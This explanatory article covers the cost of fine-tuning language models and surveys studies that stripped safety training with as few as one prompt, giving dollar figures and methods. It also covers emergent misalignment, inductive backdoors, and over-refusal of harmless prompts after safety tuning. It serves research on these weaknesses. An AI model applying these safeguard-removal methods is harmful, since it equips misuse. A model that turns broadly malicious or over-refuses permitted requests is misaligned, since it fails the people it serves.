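# How few examples and dollars it takes to change a language model's behavior by fine-tuning

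## What fine-tuning changes and how its price is counted

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a small set of new data. Businesses use it to make a general-purpose model sort customer complaints or write in a house style, and researchers use it to test how easily a model's behavior can be changed. Since 2023, experiments have changed some behaviors very cheaply. In one of the best known, fine-tuning on ten examples undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Teaching a model facts or skills it lacks has usually cost far more. This difference matters to anyone who releases a model that others can retrain. It also matters in the more speculative case of AI systems that copy themselves and retrain the copies. Comparing prices requires some idea of what training alters and what a quoted price includes.

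### From raw text to an assistant

A language model consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. Software combines the weights with a text to compute a probability for every token that might come next. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. To produce an answer, the software draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Every kind of training works by changing the weights. The training software measures how far the model's output is from a target, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction. One such update, computed from one batch of examples, is called a training step.

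Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The model starts with random weights and learns to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions, and may follow a question with five more.

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into a usable assistant. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe it as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods in *PostTrainBench*, which tests whether AI agents can do post-training unaided. They estimate that a developer's official version takes thousands of GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. Post-training includes refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful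 requests.

In most fine-tuning experiments, someone takes a developer's finished assistant and trains it a little more. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and needs only a rented chip to train it. With a closed model, the customer uploads examples to the developer, who runs the training and can inspect the data.

### SFT, RL and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. It raises the probability of each token in those answers, much as pretraining does with ordinary text. A person or another model must therefore write the answers.

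In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers instead of learning from written ones. A scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scorer may be a person, a second model or a mechanical check, such as whether code runs. If every attempt fails, there is no successful answer to reinforce, a problem SFT doesn't have. RL also tends to cost more per example, because the model has to generate many answers before each update.

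LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, concerns a separate matter, namely which numbers move, and it works with SFT and RL alike. Edward Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2021. A model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of a matrix W. LoRA freezes W and trains an added update made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW = BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where r (the rank) is much smaller than d or k. For example, if W is 4 by 4 and the rank is 1, B could be the column (1, 0, 2, 0) and A the row (3, 1, 0, 1). Their product is a 4-by-4 matrix with rows (3, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0, 0), (6, 2, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 0). Eight trained numbers determine all sixteen changes to W, but every row of changes must be a multiple of A.

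The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, which leaves 131,072 numbers to train and store, about 0.8% of the original. Training usually begins with B set to zero, so the model starts out unchanged. The finished update is a small file that a user can attach or remove.

In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) chose full fine-tuning for their experiments because LoRA and related methods can perform noticeably worse and be more sensitive to training settings.

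### Dispositions and capabilities

A disposition is what a model tends to do, such as refusing, flattering or adopting a persona. A capability is what a model can do, including the knowledge it can draw on. Elicitation means bringing out an ability the model already has, and acquisition means learning an ability or fact it did not have. Suppose a model declines to explain how a pin-tumbler lock works, then explains it correctly after fine-tuning on questions unrelated to locks. The training changed a disposition and elicited knowledge the model already had. However, a change in disposition would not enable a model to name the winner of an election held after its pretraining data ends.

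Most real cases fall between these, and researchers disagree about where to draw the line. Scores from Rank and colleagues show the difficulty. Their four small base models averaged 7.5% over seven tests before any further training. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the models scored 8.5%, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing; base models often fail to answer in the required form. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt and dropping the chat formatting, with no training, lifted the overall average to 18.1%. The best AI agent, given up to ten hours of chip time for each model and test, raised the average to 23.2% by training the models. Better prompting alone recovers about two thirds of the rise from 7.5% to 23.2%, although the whole rise could look like learning if read on its own.

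Results were quite different on one of the seven tests, function calling, which requires the model to write an exact command for another program. The base models scored 1.7% with worked examples in the prompt and 75.9% after fine-tuning. The models may have acquired a new skill, or they may have been pretrained on so much code that they could already write commands and lacked only the precise form that the test accepts. There is no agreed way to measure which description is right.

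If fifty examples are enough to teach a model a task, it is often reasonable to infer that the model already had the ability. But this inference can't support the broader claim that eliciting an existing ability takes little data, because it would make that claim true by definition. The claim needs separate evidence that the ability existed before fine-tuning, such as the original model succeeding with a better prompt or in one attempt out of a hundred. Failure under every prompt that researchers tried does not prove that the ability was absent.

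### The arithmetic of a training run

A simple rule gives the computation that training needs. For a model with N parameters and a dataset of D tokens, counting repeated readings,

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Full fine-tuning takes about six operations per weight for each token. Two come from reading the token, when each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working out the corrections takes about four more, half to carry the error back through the model's layers and half to compute the change each weight needs. LoRA avoids most of that last half because frozen weights need no change, so it takes somewhat more than four operations in total. This estimate leaves out some extra work that grows with the length of the text, which is minor for short examples.

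A job of typical size makes three passes over 500 examples of 500 tokens each, on a model with 8 billion parameters. Three passes is also the default in a cost calculator on SkillsMP, a directory of add-ons for AI agents. The job processes 500 × 500 × 3 = 750,000 tokens, which takes 6 × 8 billion × 750,000 = 3.6 × 10^16 operations. An H100, the Nvidia data-center chip used for most cost estimates in this literature, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, or about 40% of its rated peak. At that rate the job takes 90 seconds, and at $3 an hour it costs 7.5 cents.

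Pretraining the same model on 36 trillion tokens would take 48 million times as many operations as the fine-tuning, because the parameter count is the same and only the number of tokens differs. That is 1.2 million GPU-hours, or about $3.6 million.

The ratio is correct but easy to misuse. It compares a small edit with everything the model learned in pretraining, including languages, law, chemistry and programming, so it doesn't show what teaching the model one more skill would cost. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), which investigates how a model might reproduce, offers a closer comparison. Copying a model's weights takes no more than copying a file, and adjusting the copy adds one fine-tuning run, though Hintze did not test that route. Training a child model on its parent's writing took billions of tokens and days of chip time, even with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters,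 and the child acquired only part of the parent's knowledge. Billions of tokens is thousands of times the data in the 7.5-cent job, but still a tiny fraction of the data in a pretraining run.

### Prices in late 2026

The $3 hourly rate is close to the market price. The implied rental price of an H100 was $2.95 on November 28, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), with newer Nvidia chips at $6.88 (the H200), $9.52 (the B200) and $10.85 (the B300). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. Customers who commit for a year pay less, though that price has also risen, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU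 Shortage*. At these H100 prices, the example job costs between four and nine cents, and downloading the model to the rented machine may well take longer than training it.

Many users pay a fine-tuning service by the token instead of renting a chip. Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, raised its training price for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens on July 17, 2026, according to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026). The example job would cost 33 cents on Tinker, a little over four times the cost of the chip time alone. Huynh puts the usual mark-up for small models at two to four times and considers Tinker cheap for large mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

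Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model of that kind from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters. Thinking Machines' announcement *Tinker* presented it as the largest model customers could fine-tune on the service. The model uses about 32 billion parameters per token, four times as many as the 8-billion model, so training it on the same 750,000 tokens would take about 30 cents of chip time. If the service's price rose in the same proportion, to $1.76 per million tokens, the job would cost about $1.30. This is an extrapolation, and the seller has reason to charge more because it must keep a trillion weights in memory. Even at several times that price, training on a small dataset would cost less than a restaurant meal.

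RL costs more than supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI bills supervised fine-tuning by the token but charges $100 for each hour of RL training on o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*. An hour of this training costs as much as 1,300 runs of the example job.

### What a headline price leaves out

A report that an experiment cost 8 cents, or $200, normally refers to the final run, after the researchers knew what to do. The failures came earlier. Rank and colleagues printed the log of one attempt to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write code. The first run, on some 203,000 examples, hit a time limit after nearly six hours with 38% of the work done, and its output went to waste. Later runs on 20,000 and 30,000 examples succeeded. Of the nine hours and twenty minutes that the whole attempt lasted, the abandoned run took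 more than half, about $17 at $3 an hour. (The trainer in this case was an AI agent, which charged a fee of its own.)

Nobody knows in advance how many examples a change will need, and finding out also costs money. Je and Raffel fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 30 tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. Accuracy jumped with the first 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it hardly changed until the dataset passed some threshold, often in the hundreds or thousands, and then rose steeply. The model's score before training was a poor predictor of which would happen, so developers usually label some data, train, test, and label more.

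As a shortcut, Je and Raffel take 32 labeled examples from those the model is least confident about and compute the direction in which training on each would push the weights. If the directions agree, training on one example helps with the others, so a small dataset should be enough. The method predicted how quickly a task would improve to within 8.6% on average and typically saved hundreds of labels, but the underlying correlation was 0.675, so individual predictions can be well off. The 30 tasks were mostly classification and question answering, so the counts are not a reliable guide to changing a model's manner or values.

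Someone also has to make the data. If a person needs five minutes to write each of 500 examples, the set takes about 42 hours. At $25 an hour, that costs over $1,000, compared with 7.5 cents for the training. A second model can write the examples for a few dollars or less, which is one reason total costs have fallen.

The 6ND rule leaves out the cost of memory. Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the weights, the pending corrections and the training software's running averages. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 a standard H100 holds. LoRA needs less memory, so it can fine-tune such a model on one chip. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes each, fill 25 H100s by themselves, and renting those chips costs about $74 an hour in total, however short the calculation is. Compressing the weights further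 reduces the number of chips.

The first team to find a cheap method also pays for the search, failed attempts and tests that the headline price omits, but anyone who repeats a published method on the same model pays little beyond that price.

### How researchers score a change in behavior

The simplest measure of a safeguard is the refusal rate, the share of a fixed list of harmful requests that a model declines. Researchers measure it before and after fine-tuning on requests that are not in the training data, because the model could have memorized its responses to the training examples. They identify refusals by having a person or a second model judge each response, or by searching for telltale phrases.

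A falling refusal rate does not establish that the model has become useful to someone with bad intentions. It may comply in tone and produce vague or false instructions. StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Alexandra Souly and colleagues published in 2024, addresses this by grading content. A judge model notes whether the answer is a refusal and rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores

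(specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

which runs from 0 to 1. Imagine a model that refused 97 of 100 harmful requests before fine-tuning and refuses 5 afterwards, but whose answers earn only 2 for specificity and 2 for convincingness. The refusal rate has collapsed from 97% to 5%, while the average StrongREJECT score is about 0.24. Two papers could describe that same model as wholly stripped of its safeguards or as mostly harmless.

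The third measurement is an ordinary capability test, in mathematics or general knowledge for example, given before and after fine-tuning. It detects damage, since a crude edit can stop a model from refusing requests but also make it worse at other tasks. Format can mislead here too, because a fine-tuned model that has only stopped presenting its answers in the expected way will seem to have lost knowledge.

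A single run is weak evidence on any of these scales. When Rank and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 train the same small models three times, the function-calling score averaged 52.5% with a standard deviation of 40.8 points. Part of that spread comes from the agent choosing a different method each time, so an experimenter who repeats one fixed recipe should see less of it. Measuring the remaining spread still requires repeating the recipe several times, and each repetition adds the cost of another training run and another round of tests.

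## Experiments that removed safety training with few examples

In October 2023, three research teams independently showed that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo refusal training. That summer, Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 chat models, and OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both companies had invested heavily in safety training, but outsiders did not know how much of it would survive further training.

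### Late 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used the smallest datasets. They tested models on 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. The rate was 87.0% with 50 examples and 91.8% with 100, so adding more made little difference. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model was somewhat more resistant. Its rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and reached 80% with 50.

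Fine-tuning can also remove safety training from models made by organizations other than Meta and OpenAI. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight chat models from five organizations in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, all with between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A hundred examples and one GPU-hour were enough to make the models produce harmful content, even in three categories of harm that the researchers had left out of the training data. The examples were single questions in English, but the change carried over to longer conversations and to French and Chinese. By the team's count, the original safety training had used about 100,000 examples. Preparing the 100 took more work than their number suggests, because they came from a machine-written pool of more than 23,000.

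At the end of the month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model, the most capable open-weight model at its release, to answer harmful requests. They used one GPU and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95%. The fine-tuned model refused five, or 0.6%, and a person read all the answers to check the automatic count. The team also asked 103 questions about copyright, a topic absent from the training data. Judging by their totals, the fine-tuned model refused about a dozen of these, so fine-tuning removed refusals less completely on the new topic. Scores on two general tests each rose by one point, too little to be meaningful.

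In November 2023, Zhan, Fang and colleagues reported in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* that, after they fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples with OpenAI's cooperation, it gave harmful answers to 56 of 59 test requests (94.9%), up from 4 (6.8%). (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method OpenAI used for much of GPT-4's safety training.) Some had expected GPT-4, then the strongest model available, to hold up better. Three of the four harmful answers before fine-tuning were borderline cases, such as an article promoting gambling. With so few requests, the true rate after fine-tuning could be anywhere from about 86% to 98%. The 56 include answers that supplied the harmful content along with a warning.

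The team estimated that repeating the work would cost just under $245: $135 to collect the harmful requests, about $45 to answer and check them, and $63 for the fine-tuning itself. The $63 is a guess, because OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4 and the team assumed it would be 30 times the price for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Harmless data also weakened refusals

Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the customer means no harm. They fine-tuned the same models on two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, the kind of data a business might use to make a model more helpful. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% with the other. The Llama 2 model's rate rose from below 1% to 16.1% and 12.1%, respectively. (The starting rates differ from the earlier 1.8% because the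 team ran these tests with the standing instructions that came with each collection.) Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the rest, in both models and with every collection.

The harmless datasets had much smaller effects than the harmful examples, though they were far larger. The effects are still large enough to matter to a company that fine-tunes a model for schoolchildren, for example, and doesn't retest its refusals. Adding examples of refusal to the training data helped only partly. Mixing 500 of them into the first harmless dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better. Mixing 100 refusals with 100 harmful examples lowered the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still more than ten times the original model's rate.

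*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reported a larger effect on GPT-4, whose average harmfulness score rose from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5 after fine-tuning on harmless data. The study used the same scale as Qi and colleagues, again with GPT-4 as the judge, but a different list of requests. GPT-3.5 scored 4.33 on that list before any harmful fine-tuning, whereas Qi and colleagues had measured 1.13. The requests, the accompanying instructions or the version of the model must account for the gap. That difference is larger than many of the effects reported in this literature, so scores from separate studies are not directly comparable.

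### Llama 3 in minutes

In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the refusal training from Meta's Llama 3 models on a single GPU. With the standard method of the time, this took five minutes and cost less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Newer methods cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger one. The modified models scored about the same as before on ordinary tests, and they answered harmful requests about as often as models do under the most effective known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a safeguard without any training.

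Volkov's $2.50 was one-eightieth of the $200 that Lermen and colleagues had spent on a model of the same size eight months earlier. Part of the saving came from faster software and part from reusing data, so the comparison overstates the newer work's improvement. Volkov trained on two existing datasets, one of about 18,000 question-and-answer pairs and one of about 5,000, and Lermen and colleagues had already paid to build the smaller one.

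The modification was a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone with a copy of the same model could attach to it. Once one person shares such a file, others can quickly download it instead of fine-tuning the model themselves.

### A single prompt

The fewest examples used so far is one, in *GRP-Obliteration*, a paper from Microsoft (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used reinforcement learning instead of training on written answers. The model being trained wrote several answers to each prompt, and a second model scored how directly and fully each one complied (Microsoft, 2026). The researchers tried this on 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, from six families that included Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

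Each method's score was the share of harmful requests the model complied with, multiplied by the share of its ordinary ability that it kept. A method that removed refusals but badly damaged the model would therefore score low. Training on a full set of harmful prompts scored 81% on average, and training on a single prompt scored 79%. Two earlier methods, which alter the weights directly without training on examples, scored 69% and 58%.

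The single prompt asked for a fairly mild kind of harm, but the effect was general. On Sorry-Bench, a collection of harmful requests in 44 categories, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 13% of requests before training and 93% afterwards. After training, it complied with at least 60% in every category.

In a parallel experiment with an image generator, training on prompts from one category of harmful image raised the rate of harmful output in that category from 56% to nearly 90%, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on two other categories. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the effect spreads further in a language model because it learned how to answer most harmful requests in pretraining, so removing its habit of refusing exposes all of that knowledge at once. An image generator may never have learned to draw some of the forbidden content and would have to acquire that ability. They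 offer this only as a plausible explanation. If they are right, the same method has a broader effect when it only has to change a model's disposition than when it also has to teach a new capability.

### Larger models

Twenty billion parameters is small by the standards of late 2026. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) reports the cost of weakening refusals in somewhat larger models, which were needed as a tool for other research. It cost about $9 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and $25 for Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. In both cases, generating the data cost more than training ($5 versus $4 for gpt-oss-120b, and $16 versus $9 for Gemma 4). The larger model was probably cheaper to train because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 5 billion of its weights for each token.

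The largest open-weight models are more than twenty times the size of gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company released its weights on July 27, 2026, as a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to the trade publication Forkast. Forkast also reports that users can now strip the model's remaining safeguards with minimal fine-tuning, but it bases this on earlier research on other models rather than a trial on K3.

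The weights alone would fill 20 H100 chips, which together rent for about $59 an hour at the November 2026 price. Training needs more memory, so a job lasting several hours would cost roughly hundreds of dollars. That would be many times the $9 for gpt-oss-120b, but about what Zhan and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 in 2023. The estimate assumes that a modest dataset still works at this size, and it leaves out the engineering needed to spread training across so many chips, which could easily cost more than the rental.

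For some uses, a model may refuse so rarely that the cost of removing its refusals doesn't matter. The British and American government institutes that test AI models jointly assessed K3's hacking abilities before its weights came out (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Forkast reports that in this evaluation the model helped develop exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of security flaws, "without pushback".

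### The results compared

| Study | Model | Training data | Reported cost | Result before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 examples | Under $0.20 | Answers with the top harm score: 1.8% to 88.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight chat models, 7 to 13 billion parameters | 100 examples | 1 GPU-hour | Harmful answers after training, including in three categories absent from it |
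| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | About 5,000 examples | Under $200, with data | Refusals: 95% to 0.6% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 examples | Under $245, with data (estimate) | Harmful answers: 6.8% to 94.9% |
| Volkov | Llama 3 8B and 70B | About 5,000 to 18,000 examples | Under $0.50 and under $2.50, without data | Harmful answers about as frequent as under the best jailbreaks |
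| Russinovich and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, one of 15 models | 1 prompt, many sampled answers | An RL run plus fees for a judge model | Compliance on Sorry-Bench: 13% to 93% |

In these experiments, fine-tuning undid safety training with a tiny fraction of the effort developers had put into it. This held across different developers, model sizes and training methods. The safety training also failed on requests that were not in the fine-tuning data, which rules out simple memorization.

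Using more examples does not always cost more. Ten examples cost 20 cents, 340 cost $245 and several thousand cost $2.50. These figures differ mostly because some include the cost of making the data, which took about three quarters of the budget that Zhan and colleagues drew up. Someone who already has a dataset, or can have a model write one, pays only the smaller part of the total.

The table also reflects publication bias, which is hard to correct. Researchers publish the recipes that worked, and a team that failed to remove a model's refusals with ten examples would have had little to write about. The numbers are therefore evidence of what is sufficient on particular models, not an average over everyone who has tried.

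### Willing answers and useful ones

A model that agrees to a harmful request may still answer it badly. Volkov warns that the usual success rate records only whether the model attempted a reply, so a model that produced gibberish could score well. After training on one prompt, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on between 91% and 96% of requests on three widely used benchmarks, but on only 46% on StrongREJECT, which grades how specific and convincing an answer is. A publicly available version of the same model, edited to remove refusals without fine-tuning, scored 98% on two of the three benchmarks and 18% on StrongREJECT. The benchmarks contain different requests, so answer quality may not explain the whole gap.

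Fine-tuning was also less effective on harder requests. Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 requests that were more complex or more dangerous than those in their main test. The fine-tuned GPT-4 answered ten of them directly and the other six only after further prompting.

A model that complies with every request is still limited by what it knows. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out what a determined attacker might achieve. It still performed worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model from April 2025. That was reassuring about gpt-oss when OpenAI released it, but it doesn't show that later open-weight models are similarly limited.

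How much harm a cheap edit can do depends on the underlying model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measured dangerous abilities in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, with and without safeguards. The difference was greater in larger models. If removing safeguards continues to cost tens or hundreds of dollars as models become more capable, the same money will buy more dangerous help with each generation.

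Fine-tuning can also damage a model, but the evidence conflicts on whether it does more damage than editing refusals directly out of the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports that fine-tuning could lower the quality of answers, whereas direct editing did not. Russinovich and colleagues found that direct editing reduced ordinary ability more than their training did. The two groups used different models and different kinds of fine-tuning, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

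A model's average score can also hide a decline in one ability. After training on the single prompt, GPT-OSS-20B's general-knowledge score rose from 49% to 55%, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 69% to 59%. Most of the ability tests in this literature are multiple-choice exams, and a model could score as well as before on those while its long written answers got worse.

### What counts as one example

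The drop from ten examples to one is less dramatic than it sounds. Each of the ten examples that Qi and colleagues used included an answer for the model to imitate. In the Microsoft experiments, the model repeatedly wrote its own answers to the single prompt and learned from their scores, so the training set grew during the run. Much of the information came from the judge that scored the answers, a capable commercial model that could already tell a full answer from an evasive one. The count of one also doesn't include the researchers' work adjusting the method to each family of models.

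So the experiment shows how little a person has to supply, not that a model changes its behavior after seeing one piece of data. How little a person has to supply is what matters for misuse, since writing one prompt takes a minute and requires no harmful text. The number of graded answers would be a better measure of how firmly training fixes a behavior in the weights.

### Old models and new ones

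GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and the original GPT-4 are obsolete, and developers have had three years to respond, but open-weight models still have the same weakness. The 15 models in the Microsoft study included Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, all from 2025, and the $25 job in October 2026 used Gemma 4. More capable models have not been more resistant either. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, extended the group's earlier findings on GPT-4 to DeepSeek's R1 and to the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then allowed customers to fine-tune. FAR.AI had also found that larger and more capable models could be more vulnerable to some of these attacks.

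The developer of a closed model can refuse a fine-tuning job. Zhan and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing, and OpenAI began to filter some of the harmful training data. By December 2023, according to *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, its filter was blocking openly harmful datasets for GPT-4. The well-known price of 20 cents for ten examples was for OpenAI's service as it ran in autumn 2023. Open-weight models have no such filter, and the comparable price in 2026 is the cost of the data and about an hour of chip time.

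## Experiments that installed new dispositions

The ten examples that undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training removed a habit that OpenAI had added late in training. Installing a new disposition might be harder. Researchers have tried to install both good dispositions, such as caution and concern for animals, and bad ones, and have sometimes installed one by accident.

### Teaching a model to refuse

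In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) did the reverse of removing refusals. They gave safety training to three base models that had none: Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Falcon with 7 billion. They trained each model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and their answers, plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, which paired a harmful instruction with a safe answer, usually a refusal.

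Without the safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions in one test. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on three general tests moved by at most 0.6 points. Even if every example had reached the 512-token limit, training for four passes over the whole dataset would cost less than $4 at late-2026 prices.

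The side effect was over-refusal. After training with 2,000 safety examples, the model reacted with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds. The extra examples had made it refuse more readily without teaching it to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions also complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions.

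The 500 safety examples aren't comparable to the ten examples that Qi and colleagues needed to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. The safety examples made up only 2% to 5% of the training data, and the rest taught the models to follow whatever instruction they received. The models also seem to have had part of the disposition already. Even the LLaMA model trained without safety examples gave a safe answer when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, although it would argue for the same claim when instructed to. Perhaps a few hundred examples sufficed because the model could already make the judgment and only had to learn to apply it to a new kind of request.

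### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The team called this effect emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from the original experiment. Neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational produced the effect, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. The change seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant that wrote them, since an assistant that slips flaws into a customer's code has bad intentions, unlike a teacher demonstrating flaws.

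Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and paired them with wrong answers. Fine-tuning on any one of these sets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, more so than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree, so emergent misalignment counts as a disposition that fine-tuning added, not just the loss of refusal training.

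Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones to find how many it takes to cause misalignment. With health advice, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers (1,500) were subtly wrong. With code, it appeared only when three quarters of the answers (4,500) were insecure, and even then it was mild. The good examples probably counteracted the bad ones, so fewer bad examples might be enough on their own.

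Emergent misalignment also occurs in small models, but researchers disagree about how small a model can show it. According to Wang and colleagues, Edward Turner and others produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. One of their models, with 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. In contrast, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that training Qwen2.5 models on insecure code had almost no broad effect on those with up to 14 billion parameters, but a strong effect on the one with 32 billion. Turner and colleagues trained on harmful advice instead, which may explain the difference.

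The training method mattered too. The Qwen2.5 experiments used LoRA, and the broad misalignment of the 32-billion-parameter model fell close to zero as the LoRA rank rose from 1 to 64, which let more parameters change. Full fine-tuning had a similar result, so the cheaper and more restricted form of training had the wider effect on behavior. An example count for emergent misalignment is hard to interpret without the kind of data, the model and the training method.

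The form of the data matters as well as its subject. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those most closely related to misaligned behavior and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did. This suggests that examples of an assistant behaving like a villain affect a model more than stories about villains do.

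### Reversing emergent misalignment

Undoing the misalignment took far fewer examples than causing it. Wang and colleagues started with the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it on secure code. After about 140 examples (35 training steps of four each), 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training it on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

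The repair was incomplete. The model that received health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one that received secure code, so the unrelated data had mainly suppressed the wider misbehavior and had done less to remove the original habit. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their starting level after 180 steps.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied reversal more systematically in open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built harmful and harmless training sets for 12 combinations of a subject (medicine, finance or sports) and a task (advising, tutoring, critiquing or summarizing). Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another but less easily from one task to another. For example, a model that had learned to give bad medical advice would also give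 bad financial advice, but its summaries were less affected. However, training on harmless data from almost any one of the 12 combinations brought misaligned answers close to zero, whichever combination had caused the problem. Each run took 20 to 75 minutes on one GPU, which would cost $1 to $4 at $3 an hour.

These models had been well-behaved assistants before the harmful fine-tuning, and the short repair restored their original disposition, which was probably still present in the weights. Nobody has shown that 140 examples could produce a trustworthy assistant from a model that had never been one, so we can't conclude that good dispositions always take less fine-tuning to install than bad ones.

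### Small datasets with unforeseen effects

Betley and colleagues published further examples in December 2025, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. In the best-known case, they fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it began to answer questions on other subjects as if it were living in the 19th century, when a person who used those names would most likely have lived.

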